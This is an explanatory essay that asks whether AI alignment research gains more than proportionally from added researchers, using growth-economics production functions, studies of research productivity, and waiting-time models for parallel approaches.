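# Does a young field like AI alignment have increasing returns to researchers?

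## What increasing returns to researchers would mean

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including future systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Some researchers run experiments on existing models, and others work on theory about systems that nobody has built yet. The field is young, and its full-time researchers number in the hundreds. They disagree about which problems matter most and what would count as a solution.

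People who argue over how fast the field should grow are often arguing, without saying so, about how much progress additional researchers would bring. If the field went from 300 researchers to 600, its yearly progress might less than double, exactly double, or more than double. Economists call these diminishing, constant and increasing returns to scale. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a review of studies of universities and national research systems, applies these terms to the case where every input, including equipment, grows by the same proportion. The question about alignment is narrower because it concerns only researchers, and the answer may depend on whether computing power, money and experienced supervisors grow along with them.

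### The returns exponent

Write N for the number of researchers and Y for what they produce in a year. The simplest formula that allows all three answers is

Y = C × N^ε

where C is a constant and ε is the returns exponent. Doubling N multiplies Y by 2^ε, whatever the value of C. Returns are increasing if ε is above 1, constant if it equals 1, and diminishing if it is below 1.

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, fitted a formula of this kind to the literatures of six fields. They got 0.78 for research on prions, the misshapen proteins that cause mad cow disease, and 1.37 for quantum computing once that field was gaining about 1,000 new authors a year. They related each year's new papers to the number of new authors that year, so the two values are better used as examples of a plausible ε than as measurements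 of progress. Applied to a field of 300 people, they give the following.

| ε | Output after doubling to 600 | Output per researcher after doubling | Researchers needed to double the output of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1.72 times as much | 86% of before | about 730 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | unchanged | 600 |
| 1.37 | 2.58 times as much | 129% of before | about 500 |

The gaps widen as a field grows. Going from 300 to 3,000 researchers multiplies output by about 6 in the first row, 10 in the second and more than 23 in the third.

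The exponent ε also determines how much the marginal researcher, the next person to join, contributes. Differentiating the formula shows that this person adds ε times the average output of those already there, which is 78% of the average if ε is 0.78 and 137% if ε is 1.37.

The exponent may change as a field grows. Quantum computing had an ε of 1.00 in the data of Bettencourt and colleagues before it reached 1.37. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues for a similar pattern in *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*. A fifth employee can easily add more than the fourth did, because staff begin to specialise and fixed costs are spread over more people. Much later, the charity saturates its market, bureaucracy sets in, and returns diminish. Total output then follows an S-shaped curve, and ε depends on where along the curve one measures it.

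A field with fixed overhead can have increasing returns by the doubling test even though each added researcher contributes the same amount. Suppose that administration, journals and conferences occupy 60 people however large the field is, and that everyone else produces one unit a year. Then 300 people produce 240 units and 600 people produce 540, or 2.25 times as much. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how impact varies with the resources behind a project, makes the general point that average costs can fall even when marginal returns do not improve.

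According to the same essay, returns should also diminish more steeply in the short run, when other inputs have had no time to adjust. A field that doubles within a year has the same number of experienced supervisors as before. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that the typical lag between encountering a new idea and publishing on it was between 1.4 and 5 years in the six fields they studied, so a recent burst of hiring provides little evidence about ε in either direction.

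### High returns and increasing returns

A newcomer can contribute a great deal to a young field and still contribute less than the person who joined just before. If ε = 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred researchers produce 10 units a year and ten thousand produce 100. The next person to join adds about 0.05 units in the small field and 0.005 in the large one. Someone choosing between the two would therefore contribute ten times as much by joining the small field, even though both have diminishing returns.

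The easy discoveries in a young field are a reason to expect diminishing returns, because people make them first and the ones left over are harder. Much of the debate about alignment overlooks this. These easy discoveries, or "low-hanging fruit", are the usual evidence that a young field has a lot to offer newcomers. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many dissimilar problems, in which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of progress over a reasonable range. Going from 300 researchers to 600 would then achieve as much as going from 150 to 300, but would take twice as many new people.

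Cotton-Barratt expects returns at the start of a field to grow faster than logarithmically. He cites a count by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root of that total in new ones. He says it is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress. Even if it tracks progress well, a square root means that doubling the researchers multiplies output by only 1.41, so returns still diminish. If a good student can find something new in alignment in a single summer, that is evidence of high returns, but an argument for increasing returns would have to show that the next student will find more because the first one was there.

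### Output per year and time to a goal

Many people in alignment care less about yearly output than about whether the field will solve its central problem before some date. If researchers can divide all the work among themselves, doubling yearly output halves the time needed. Work that would take 300 people twenty years would then take 600 people 11.6 years at ε = 0.78, ten years at ε = 1, and 7.7 years at ε = 1.37.

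Some work can't be divided among more researchers, because an experiment may need the result of the one before, or a few people may need to develop an idea for years before anyone else can use it. Suppose this serial work takes eight of the twenty years. Doubling the researchers then shortens only the other twelve, so the total falls to 14 years at ε = 1 and to 12.6 at ε = 1.37. In the second case, yearly output on the divisible part rises to more than two and a half times its previous level, but the time to the goal falls by only a little more than a third. The alignment researcher Nate Soares uses the word "stacking" for the case where added people shorten the time to a goal in proportion to their number. Serial work can prevent stacking even in a field with increasing returns in output per year.

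### Papers and progress

Nobody can count progress directly, so studies count papers, citations or patents. AI Impacts warns that these counts may not correspond to knowledge gained, and Bettencourt and colleagues did not try to separate influential papers from the rest.

Paper counts can rise for reasons that have little to do with how researchers build on one another. Jennifer Dudley-Nicholson's *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies* (January 2026) reports on an analysis of more than 41.2 million research papers by a team at the University of Chicago and Tsinghua University, first released as the preprint *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024). The analysis found that scientists who use AI tools publish three times as many papers as those who do not, while the number of topics under study shrinks by almost five per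 cent. A narrower range of topics need not mean less progress, and scientists who take up AI may have been more prolific anyway. But if a field doubled in size while all its members adopted such tools and tripled their output, it would publish six times as many papers. Fitting the formula to those counts would give an ε of about 2.6, which would look like strongly increasing returns. Most of that would come from the tools, and the field might be no nearer to solving its problem.

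### What "preparadigmatic" means

In alignment the gap between papers and progress is especially hard to close, because researchers have no agreed test of progress. This is part of what people mean when they call the field preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of model solutions, problems, methods and standards that lets researchers build on one another's results. A preparadigmatic field lacks one, and its researchers work in competing schools. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from a group that works on the theory of goal-directed systems, applies the term to alignment because researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems they want a paradigm for, but not on concepts, theories or methods. The label may fit only part of the field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes much empirical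 alignment work as looking like normal science, Kuhn's name for research inside a paradigm. Conceptual work looks different and is harder to evaluate, because the main way to check it is for people to think about it. If that is right, alignment may have two values of ε, one for each kind of work.

### The two arguments

The case for increasing returns is that little has been tried in a young field. Newcomers can reach the frontier quickly, and so many easy discoveries remain that a few hundred more people will not exhaust them. Discoveries also make more recombination possible, which means making new ideas by joining existing ones. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas, since 300 ideas form 44,850 pairs and 600 form 179,700, about four times as many. Most pairs will be worthless, but if a steady fraction are useful, the supply of good ideas will grow faster than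 the number of researchers. A larger field also has room for specialists, so people who are good at building experimental tools can do only that, and everyone else can use the tools. Each new researcher therefore makes the others more productive, and doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the progress.

Opponents reply that researchers can combine results only if they understand them in the same way and have grounds to trust them. When schools work on different problems, one school's results don't answer another's questions. When they use different methods, groups can't easily repeat or extend each other's work, and without common standards nobody knows which of several hundred new papers to build on. Newcomers must either work out the basics for themselves or join whichever agenda is most visible. Meanwhile, the few people with real insight give up research time to teach the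 newcomers and read their work. Doubling the number of researchers in such a field produces twice as much early-stage work but hardly any more progress. Its ε is close to zero, and could be negative if the burden on experienced researchers outweighs what the newcomers add.

### What follows for growing the field

Suppose a funder can support 600 researchers to work on two equally important problems, and 300 people working on either problem would make one unit of progress a year. Splitting the researchers evenly yields two units a year. Putting all 600 on one problem yields 1.72 units if ε = 0.78 (diminishing returns) and 2.58 units if ε = 1.37 (increasing returns), so concentrating them produces more progress only if returns are increasing.

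A common rule among philanthropists, that additional work is most valuable on neglected problems, also depends on diminishing returns. *Concave and convex altruism* derives the rule from logarithmic returns. If progress grows with the logarithm of the resources already spent, the value of the next unit is inversely proportional to those resources. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* adds that the rule works well if resources are spread across problems at random, but other funders usually have reasons for their choices, so a field may be small because it is unpromising.

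If returns are increasing, a small field should grow quickly, and a large addition produces more per person than a small one. The size of the difference depends on ε. If ε is 1.37, adding 30 people to a field of 300 raises output by about 14%, or 0.47% for each new person, while adding 300 raises it by 158%, or 0.53% each. That difference is hardly a reason to refuse the 30. Small additions do much worse where a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. Funders then need to coordinate, because a contribution that is nearly useless alone may be very valuable if nine other funders back the same project. 80,000 Hours argues that people who wrongly assume diminishing returns put too much into founding new organisations and too little into enlarging small ones, and end up with many small groups and no large successes. That argument concerns organisations, whose managers can assign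 specialists to tasks. Nobody has that authority over a research field, so the gains from size may be harder to achieve.

If returns are near zero until researchers agree on methods, agreement has to come before growth. Funders would do more good by spending money on common definitions, standard test problems and careful replication than on recruitment, since a field that raises its ε first gets more from everyone it hires afterwards. A funder who accepts the division between empirical and conceptual alignment work could expand the experimental teams now and keep the conceptual groups small until they have something newcomers can build on.

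## Economic models: easy discoveries, duplication and recombination

Growth economists have a formula that covers most of what people argue about here: easy discoveries running out, researchers duplicating each other's work, and old results helping with new ones. They built it to explain why rich economies grow at a fairly steady rate although they employ more and more researchers. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this and proposed a more flexible version.

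### The idea production function

Jones's version is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it, and L is the number of researchers (N in the earlier formula). The constant δ covers everything that makes research easier or harder in general, such as the quality of the tools.

The exponent λ measures how the rate of discovery changes when more people work at the same time, with existing knowledge held fixed. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ = 0.75, they are only 1.68 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing here. A second factory that copies the first doubles the supply of goods, but a second research team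 that copies the first produces another copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing. The algebra also allows λ above 1, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they hinder each other, for instance because specialists build tools for everyone else.

The exponent φ describes how the existing stock of knowledge affects the next discovery. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) calls positive values "standing on shoulders" and negative values "fishing out". If φ = 0.5, a fourfold increase in knowledge doubles what each researcher discovers in a year. If φ = −1, the same increase cuts it to a quarter, because people have already made the easy discoveries. In any real field, past discoveries both help researchers and leave fewer easy ones to make, and φ is the net effect.

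Suppose that L stays constant and that the field starts with almost no knowledge. Moving the terms in A to one side gives A^(−φ) dA = δ L^λ dt. For φ below 1, integrating both sides gives A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) δ L^λ t, and therefore

A = [(1−φ) δ t]^(1/(1−φ)) × L^(λ/(1−φ))

If two fields differ only in size, their accumulated knowledge after the same number of years differs only in the last factor. The returns exponent for accumulated knowledge is therefore ε = λ/(1−φ), which is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. Jones finds the same ratio when the workforce grows at a steady rate, with knowledge growing λ/(1−φ) times as fast as the workforce.

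With λ fixed at 0.75, the result depends heavily on φ.

| φ | ε | Accumulated knowledge with twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.83 times as much |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.68 times as much |
| −1 | 0.375 | 1.30 times as much |

In the first weeks after the number of researchers doubles, discoveries come 1.68 times as fast in every row. The rows differ later, as the extra knowledge makes further discoveries easier or harder. Someone who measured the field's output shortly after a burst of hiring would therefore find diminishing returns even in the first row.

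A real field also starts with knowledge borrowed from neighbouring fields, which delays increasing returns further. While researchers rely mostly on borrowed knowledge, their own results hardly change their productivity. With φ = 0.5, doubling the workforce more than doubles the new knowledge produced only over a period long enough for the original workforce to add a little over twice as much knowledge as the field borrowed.

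### Easy discoveries without spillovers

The bottom row, with φ = −1, represents the pure low-hanging-fruit argument. Knowledge grows with the square root of time, so a field that makes ten units of progress in its first year needs three more years for the next ten and five more for the ten after that. Ten times as many researchers would accumulate only 2.4 times as much knowledge over the same period, so each would contribute about a quarter as much.

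If easy discoveries are so plentiful that new researchers barely reduce the supply, φ is close to zero and ε equals λ. Easy discoveries alone can't raise ε any higher, so returns are constant if nobody duplicates anyone else's work and diminishing otherwise. Making discoveries even easier raises δ, which multiplies the output of small and large fields by the same factor and so doesn't change ε.

With λ = 0.75, increasing returns require knowledge spillovers strong enough to put φ above 0.25. That means each doubling of knowledge must make every researcher at least 19% more productive, after subtracting whatever is lost as easy discoveries run out. Returns could also increase if specialisation and shared tools raised λ above 1. Advocates of rapid growth in alignment therefore have to show that particular results, datasets or methods save other researchers a good deal of work.

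### Time to a goal

For people with a deadline, it is more useful to solve the equation for time than for knowledge. The time a field needs to reach a given level of knowledge is proportional to 1/L^λ, whatever the value of φ. Work that would take 300 people 20 years takes 600 people 11.9 years in all four rows of the table.

This is consistent with an ε of 1.5 because knowledge grows with the square of time at φ = 0.5, so most of it arrives late. A field that reaches each milestone somewhat earlier therefore has much more total knowledge by any fixed date, even though it has not halved the wait for any particular result. If a field instead produced a constant amount each year, and doubling its researchers multiplied that amount by 2.83, it would reach a twenty-year goal in about seven years. Stacking, in Soares's sense, requires λ = 1 in this model, because spillovers from past results can't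 make up for duplication among people working at the same time.

### Recombination and the work of testing

The usual argument for a positive φ is recombination. Weitzman's *Recombinant growth* (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. Much invention does seem to work this way. Charles Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas which found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to over 75% in recent decades.

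The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas, but someone has to find out which pairs are useful. When Romer talked about the vast number of possible combinations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth ultimately depends less on generating potential ideas than on turning them into something usable.

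The time it takes to test combinations of ideas limits the gains from adding researchers. Suppose that each researcher brings one idea and can test ten pairs of ideas a year, and that a steady fraction of pairs are useful. Ten researchers can test all 45 of their pairs in the first year, and twenty can test all 190, so doubling the field multiplies its output by 4.2. Forty researchers have 780 pairs but time to test only 400, and eighty have 3,160 but time for only 800. From about 21 researchers onwards, output is proportional to the number of researchers. If testing a single pair takes a researcher a whole year, output is proportional from three researchers onwards.

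So recombination can produce strongly increasing returns in a very small field, and these returns last longer when people can test ideas faster. Empirical work on existing AI models, where an experiment may take a few days, would benefit for longer than conceptual work, which is harder to check. A field can also prolong increasing returns by getting better at guessing which pairs of ideas are worth testing.

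### The best of many combinations

Counting useful pairs gives them all the same weight, but one very good idea can matter more than hundreds of decent ones. Charles Jones considers the case where only the best combination counts. In his model, each of n ingredients can be included in a recipe or left out, so there are 2^n possible recipes. Each recipe's quality is drawn at random from a distribution. How much the best recipe improves as n grows depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as quality rises.

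With an exponential tail, the chance that a recipe's quality exceeds x is e^(−x). Among K recipes, about K × e^(−x) will have a quality above x. That number falls to one when x equals the natural logarithm of K, so the best recipe has a quality of roughly ln K. With n ingredients, K = 2^n, so the best quality is roughly 0.69 × n. It grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though the number of recipes grows exponentially.

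A Pareto tail is much heavier. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², then by the same reasoning the best of K recipes has a value of about the square root of K, which is 2^(n/2).

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Best recipe, exponential tail | Best recipe, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 13.9 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27.7 | 1.05 million |

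If quality follows a bell curve, the best recipe improves in proportion to the square root of n, even more slowly than with an exponential tail.

Jones relates ingredients to researchers with his old production function, replacing A with n. The number of ingredients researchers have evaluated then rises with L to the power λ/(1−φ). The quality of the best idea rises with the same exponent if the distribution of quality has an exponential tail, and with half that exponent if it is a bell curve. With a bell curve, a field with an ε of 1.5 in ingredients therefore has an ε of only 0.75 in the quality of its best idea. Unless the tail is heavy, increasing returns still have to come from λ and φ, not from the huge number of combinations.

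Jones's calculation is also optimistic about testing, because it assumes that evaluating the twenty-first ingredient reveals the quality of more than a million new recipes. If people have to try recipes one at a time, the number they try is proportional to the number of researchers. If 300 researchers try ten recipes each and quality has an exponential tail, the best of the 3,000 recipes has a quality of about 8.0. Each doubling of the workforce adds about 0.7, which is Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic pattern. With the Pareto tail above, doubling the workforce multiplies the best result by 1.41. Returns would increase only if the tail were so heavy that the average quality of a recipe was infinite.

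Jones compares his model, in which the distribution of ideas has a thin tail, with an earlier one by Samuel Kortum, in which ideas come from a Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail. In Kortum's model, valuable ideas are large enough that a constant number each year can sustain economic growth. With a thin tail, valuable ideas are small, so the yearly number has to keep rising. Jones takes the substantial rise in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications as support for thin tails. This evidence is indirect, because such counts can rise for many reasons. It also covers whole economies, and a field that is waiting for one conceptual breakthrough may be drawing from a different distribution.

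### Measured research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of how research gets harder. Its main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues divide a growth rate by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. In the 2017 working-paper version, US research effort rises 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slows somewhat, so growth per researcher falls by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years. Growth per researcher also falls by about 5% a year for crop yields, and it falls in more than 85% of the companies in their sample.

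The working paper summarises each case with a number, β, for how quickly proportional improvements become harder as technology advances. Its model is Jones's production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β, so ε = 1/β. Some of its estimates convert to ε as follows.

| Line of research | β | φ if λ = 1 | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Company sales, over three decades | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
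| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | −2.4 | 0.29 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | −2.8 to −5.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | −3.5 to −6.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The 2019 online appendix by Bloom and colleagues adjusts for wages in other ways and reports a β of 2.5 or 2.6 for the US economy, or an ε of about 0.4. The β for Moore's Law stays at 0.2.

These figures can't separate duplication from easy discoveries running out. When knowledge and the workforce both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates gives λ/(1−φ), but not λ or φ separately. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the same ε of 0.29 for the US economy implies a φ of about −1.55 instead of −2.4.

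Moore's Law, in the top row, is the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, yet its ε is 5, far above the threshold for increasing returns. This is because the result depends on the unit of progress. Chip research has sharply diminishing returns when progress is measured in doublings, but enormous increasing returns when it is measured in transistors per chip. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense. It finds it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes more people than the first doubling did. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the issue and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

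The appendix's count of new drug approvals is a check that doesn't depend on exponential growth. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose ninefold and approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of five, so annual approvals less than doubled. An approval may be worth more or less than it was in 1970.

In any field, ε depends on the unit used to measure knowledge. If a field's ε is 0.75 when people measure its knowledge by A, it is 1.5 when they measure it by A². Alignment has no agreed unit, so an ε from corn or computer chips has no clear meaning for alignment. The choice of unit doesn't affect λ. The time people take to reach a particular state of knowledge is the same in any unit, and it depends on the number of researchers only through λ.

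### From mature lines of research to a new one

Bloom and colleagues chose lines of research with decades of data and a clear measure of progress, such as bushels per acre or deaths from a disease. Researchers in these areas already agreed on what they were trying to improve. The results are good evidence that φ eventually becomes negative in many areas, at least for proportional improvements, but they provide little evidence about the years when a field is still working out its basic tools.

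Research productivity in cancer, measured as the fall in mortality per publication or clinical trial, rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then declined, both for cancer as a whole and for breast cancer. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later, at least in some areas. But cancer research was already a large field in 1975, so that decade may be better described as a new wave of treatments than as the early years of a field. Bloom and colleagues also concede that research productivity could be constant in opening up entirely new product lines, if the number of people doing it has not been rising, but they consider this unlikely.

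In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion even for mature areas. They linked US patents to census data on firms and reproduced the basic pattern, in which research spending has tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. But across all firms, patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell only among the publicly traded companies that earlier studies had relied on. The link between a firm's patents and its growth also held up. The growth that patents don't account for declined, so the low ε for the US economy may partly reflect obstacles outside research. As Fort and colleagues point out, however, patents cover only some ideas. Unpatented ideas may have become harder to find.

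Their study also contains something close to an estimate of λ. They compared each firm with itself over time to measure how its patents changed with its research spending, after removing the effects of each five-year period. The exponent was 0.26 at the start of the period and 0.48 at the end, so doubling spending raises patents by 20% to 39%. If a research field had the same λ, doubling its workforce would shorten a twenty-year task to between 14 and 17 years. Increasing returns in accumulated knowledge would also then require a φ of at least 0.52.

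That conclusion depends heavily on the "if". The estimates are not causal, errors in measured spending tend to lower them, and they leave out whatever other firms gain from a patent. They may also be too high for a research field, because nobody can stop independent groups from duplicating each other's work the way a manager can with employees. Still, none of this evidence suggests that λ is near 1.

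Later recruits may also differ from earlier ones. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that average research productivity falls temporarily as workers with varied abilities move from production into research. Output per person could likewise fall for a while in a field that recruits quickly, even if discoveries had not become harder to make.

### Cheap entry and the burden of knowledge

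The production function treats a newcomer as productive from the first day, but most sciences require years of study first. Benjamin Jones, another economist, examines this training time in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). He starts from Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. Researchers have to climb up first, and the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates.

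He tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999 and on the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch technologies between patents, which suggests narrower expertise.

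Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields with deeper knowledge, but age at first invention was about the same in deep and shallow fields. Jones explains this by arguing that people choose fields that demand little study until crowding lowers the rewards there to the level of other fields. At that point, people spend equally long on education in every field, but those years cover much more of the subject in a shallow field.

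In a young field, one person can know most of what matters and work on several parts of a problem without a team. This makes each newcomer more productive and recruitment cheaper, but it does not create increasing returns, because the advantage shrinks as the field accumulates results. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as easy discoveries running out, so it belongs with the forces that lower φ. The growing burden does give a funder a reason to recruit early, because training the same person ten years later would take longer.

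The burden also depends on how well a field organises what it knows. A good textbook can replace a hundred papers, and newcomers no longer have to study approaches that have been discredited. In a field with several competing schools, newcomers may have to learn all of them before they can choose one, so learning the field may take a long time even though it has few established results.

### Results that other researchers can't use

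In all these models, A is a single stock of knowledge that every researcher can draw on. Splitting up that stock changes the result considerably. Suppose λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, so ε = 1.5, and 300 researchers are divided into ten schools of 30 that can't use each other's results. Even if no two schools ever discover the same thing, together they accumulate only 32% as much knowledge as a united field of 300 would. If newcomers then double the field to 600 by starting ten more schools of the same size, its knowledge exactly doubles, so ε has dropped from 1.5 to 1. If the newcomers join the existing schools instead, knowledge grows by a factor of 2.83.

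Trammell makes a related criticism of the production function. If λ is constant, the function implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, but no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Some steps must wait for others, and people need ways to divide the work, learn from one another's results and put the pieces together. Trammell treats these ways of working as a technology that improves over time and limits how many researchers a field can use at once. He believes a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. His examples come from industrial and AI research, where a test can usually settle whether something works.

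Charles Jones's recipe model also assumes that researchers learn the true quality of each recipe they evaluate and keep the best. If their judgements contain errors, a recipe may look best partly because they overrated it. If large errors are more common than large differences in real quality, testing more recipes mainly produces larger overestimates, and the chosen recipe is hardly better than average. A field in that position could double its researchers and produce far more combinations, but still base its next work on the wrong ones.

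## Models of search when nobody knows which approach will work

The production function treats all researchers as adding to one stock of knowledge. Nate Soares doubts that the most able people in alignment do this. He thinks each newcomer with the skill and drive to lead research pursues a new direction, whereas if their work added up, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early leaders, gain nothing from each other's research programmes, and the arrival of the theorist John Wentworth sped up neither of them.

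Soares allows that a leading researcher occasionally finds one or two people who think the same way they do and, with their help and good administrative support, might work about twice as fast. He tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction. All failed, though he adds that someone else might succeed. He doesn't consider this a fault in the field, because the range of ideas to explore is very wide, few people have an intuition that could guide them to a solution, and those intuitions rarely point the same way.

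Soares worries about how long each approach takes. If every leading researcher's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, the field would finish 30 years after the first of them began, however many others joined. He offers this as a crude toy model and accepts that real approaches differ in length, so extra people save at least a little time. How much they save depends on assumptions that both sides usually leave unstated.

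### The wait for the first success

Suppose a field tries n approaches at once, each with a team of the same size, and the teams never help each other. The field reaches its goal when the first team succeeds. Doubling the number of researchers doubles n.

If every approach takes exactly 30 years, trying more of them at once saves no time. But if 30 years is only the average, and an unfinished approach has the same chance of succeeding in any given month however long it has been running, the finishing time has an exponential distribution. The chance that an approach is still unfinished after t years is then e^(−t/30). If the approaches are independent, the chance that all n are unfinished is e^(−t/30) raised to the nth power, or e^(−nt/30). The time to the first success is therefore also exponential, with a mean of 30/n years. With four approaches, the first success takes 7.5 years on average,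 a quarter of the time for one approach, even though nobody cooperates.

The exponential model implies that a team in its first month is as likely to succeed as a team with twenty years of experience. With 300 approaches, the average wait would be about five weeks. Most people would expect a team to need some years to develop its concepts before success is possible. If this serial work takes 10 years and the remaining time is random with a mean of 20 years, the average wait for the first success among n approaches is 10 + 20/n years. Doubling the number of approaches from ten to twenty then shortens the average wait from 12 years to 11.

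The chance of success could also change gradually as an approach gets older. In the Weibull distribution, which covers this case, the chance that an approach is unfinished after t years is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k is the shape. If k = 1, this is the exponential model. If k is above 1, success becomes more likely the longer an approach has run, and if k is below 1, it becomes less likely. Running n approaches multiplies the exponent by n, which is the same as dividing s by n^(1/k), so the average wait is proportional to n^(−1/k).

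With k = 0.5, doubling the number of approaches cuts the wait to a quarter. Measured by the time to the goal, ε is 2, so returns increase strongly even without any cooperation. This happens because half of all approaches finish within about seven years, while a few extremely slow ones pull the average up to 30, so each additional approach adds another chance at a quick success.

A shape above 1 arises when an approach needs several breakthroughs in sequence. Suppose it needs three, each taking an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 years. A team will rarely make all three quickly, so adding approaches helps less than it would if each needed only one breakthrough. When n is large, the wait falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many approaches.

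The table gives the average wait in years under each assumption.

| Approaches | Always 30 years | 10 serial years, then a random part | Three breakthroughs in sequence | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 9.7 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 30 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

A single approach takes 30 years on average in every column, so Soares and his critics could agree on that average and still disagree completely about the value of more approaches. To resolve this, they would have to settle how often an approach succeeds much faster than average. With k = 0.5, about 23% of approaches succeed in their first year, and twenty approaches would have a 99% chance of producing at least one solution in that time. That is hard to believe of alignment, so the k = 0.5 column mainly shows that increasing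 returns are possible in principle.

Histories of solved problems could help choose between the other columns if they recorded when each approach began and included the approaches that failed. If dozens of teams worked on each of many comparable problems and none succeeded in less than eight years, that would be good evidence for serial time. Contests with varying numbers of entrants can provide similar evidence on a smaller scale. A list of famous successes is less useful because it leaves out how many people were trying.

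### More leaders or more help for each leader

The same assumptions determine whether additional people should start new approaches or support existing ones. Suppose there are 40 people, and three helpers can make one leader twice as fast, as Soares thinks possible. If an approach takes 10 serial years plus a random time that averages 20 years, ten leaders with three helpers each need 6 years on average, while forty people working on separate approaches need 10.5. Under the exponential model, the ten teams need 1.5 years and the forty separate researchers need 0.75. Serial time is therefore a reason to spend money on making a few people faster. That reason is stronger if, as Soares believes, few of the forty could lead an approach.

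*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, an online discussion prompted by Soares's arguments, contains several suggestions for how to do this. Brendan Long proposes relieving researchers of as many unnecessary tasks as possible, including cooking and mowing the lawn, and giving them access to experts who can directly answer questions they would otherwise have to look into themselves. Nathan Helm-Burger hopes that AI models fine-tuned to assist with research could speed up individual researchers without being able to do all the research alone. These measures shorten the random part and also the serial years, which new approaches can't shorten. None of them makes one leader's results useful to another, so the gain stops once each leader has enough help.

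### Serial work inside one programme

Serial work also limits how fast people can solve a problem, even if they agree completely on what to do. Soares illustrates this with a problem that takes 1,000 person-years. Pieces that one person can finish in five years each make up 900 of those. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

Twenty people would need 50 years to finish the whole job. Forty would need 25, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones. Four hundred would also need 25 years, because the long pieces would not be finished any sooner. So ε is 1 up to 40 people and 0 after that.

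Soares doesn't expect such efficiency in practice. He suggests that perhaps a tenth of the people would do the divisible part correctly, and only half the time. In that case, 900 person-years of useful work would take 18,000 person-years of effort. A field of 360 people would need about 50 years for this part, and a field of 720 would need about 25. So a field of several hundred people could still halve its remaining time by doubling, but the serial work would prevent any further gain.

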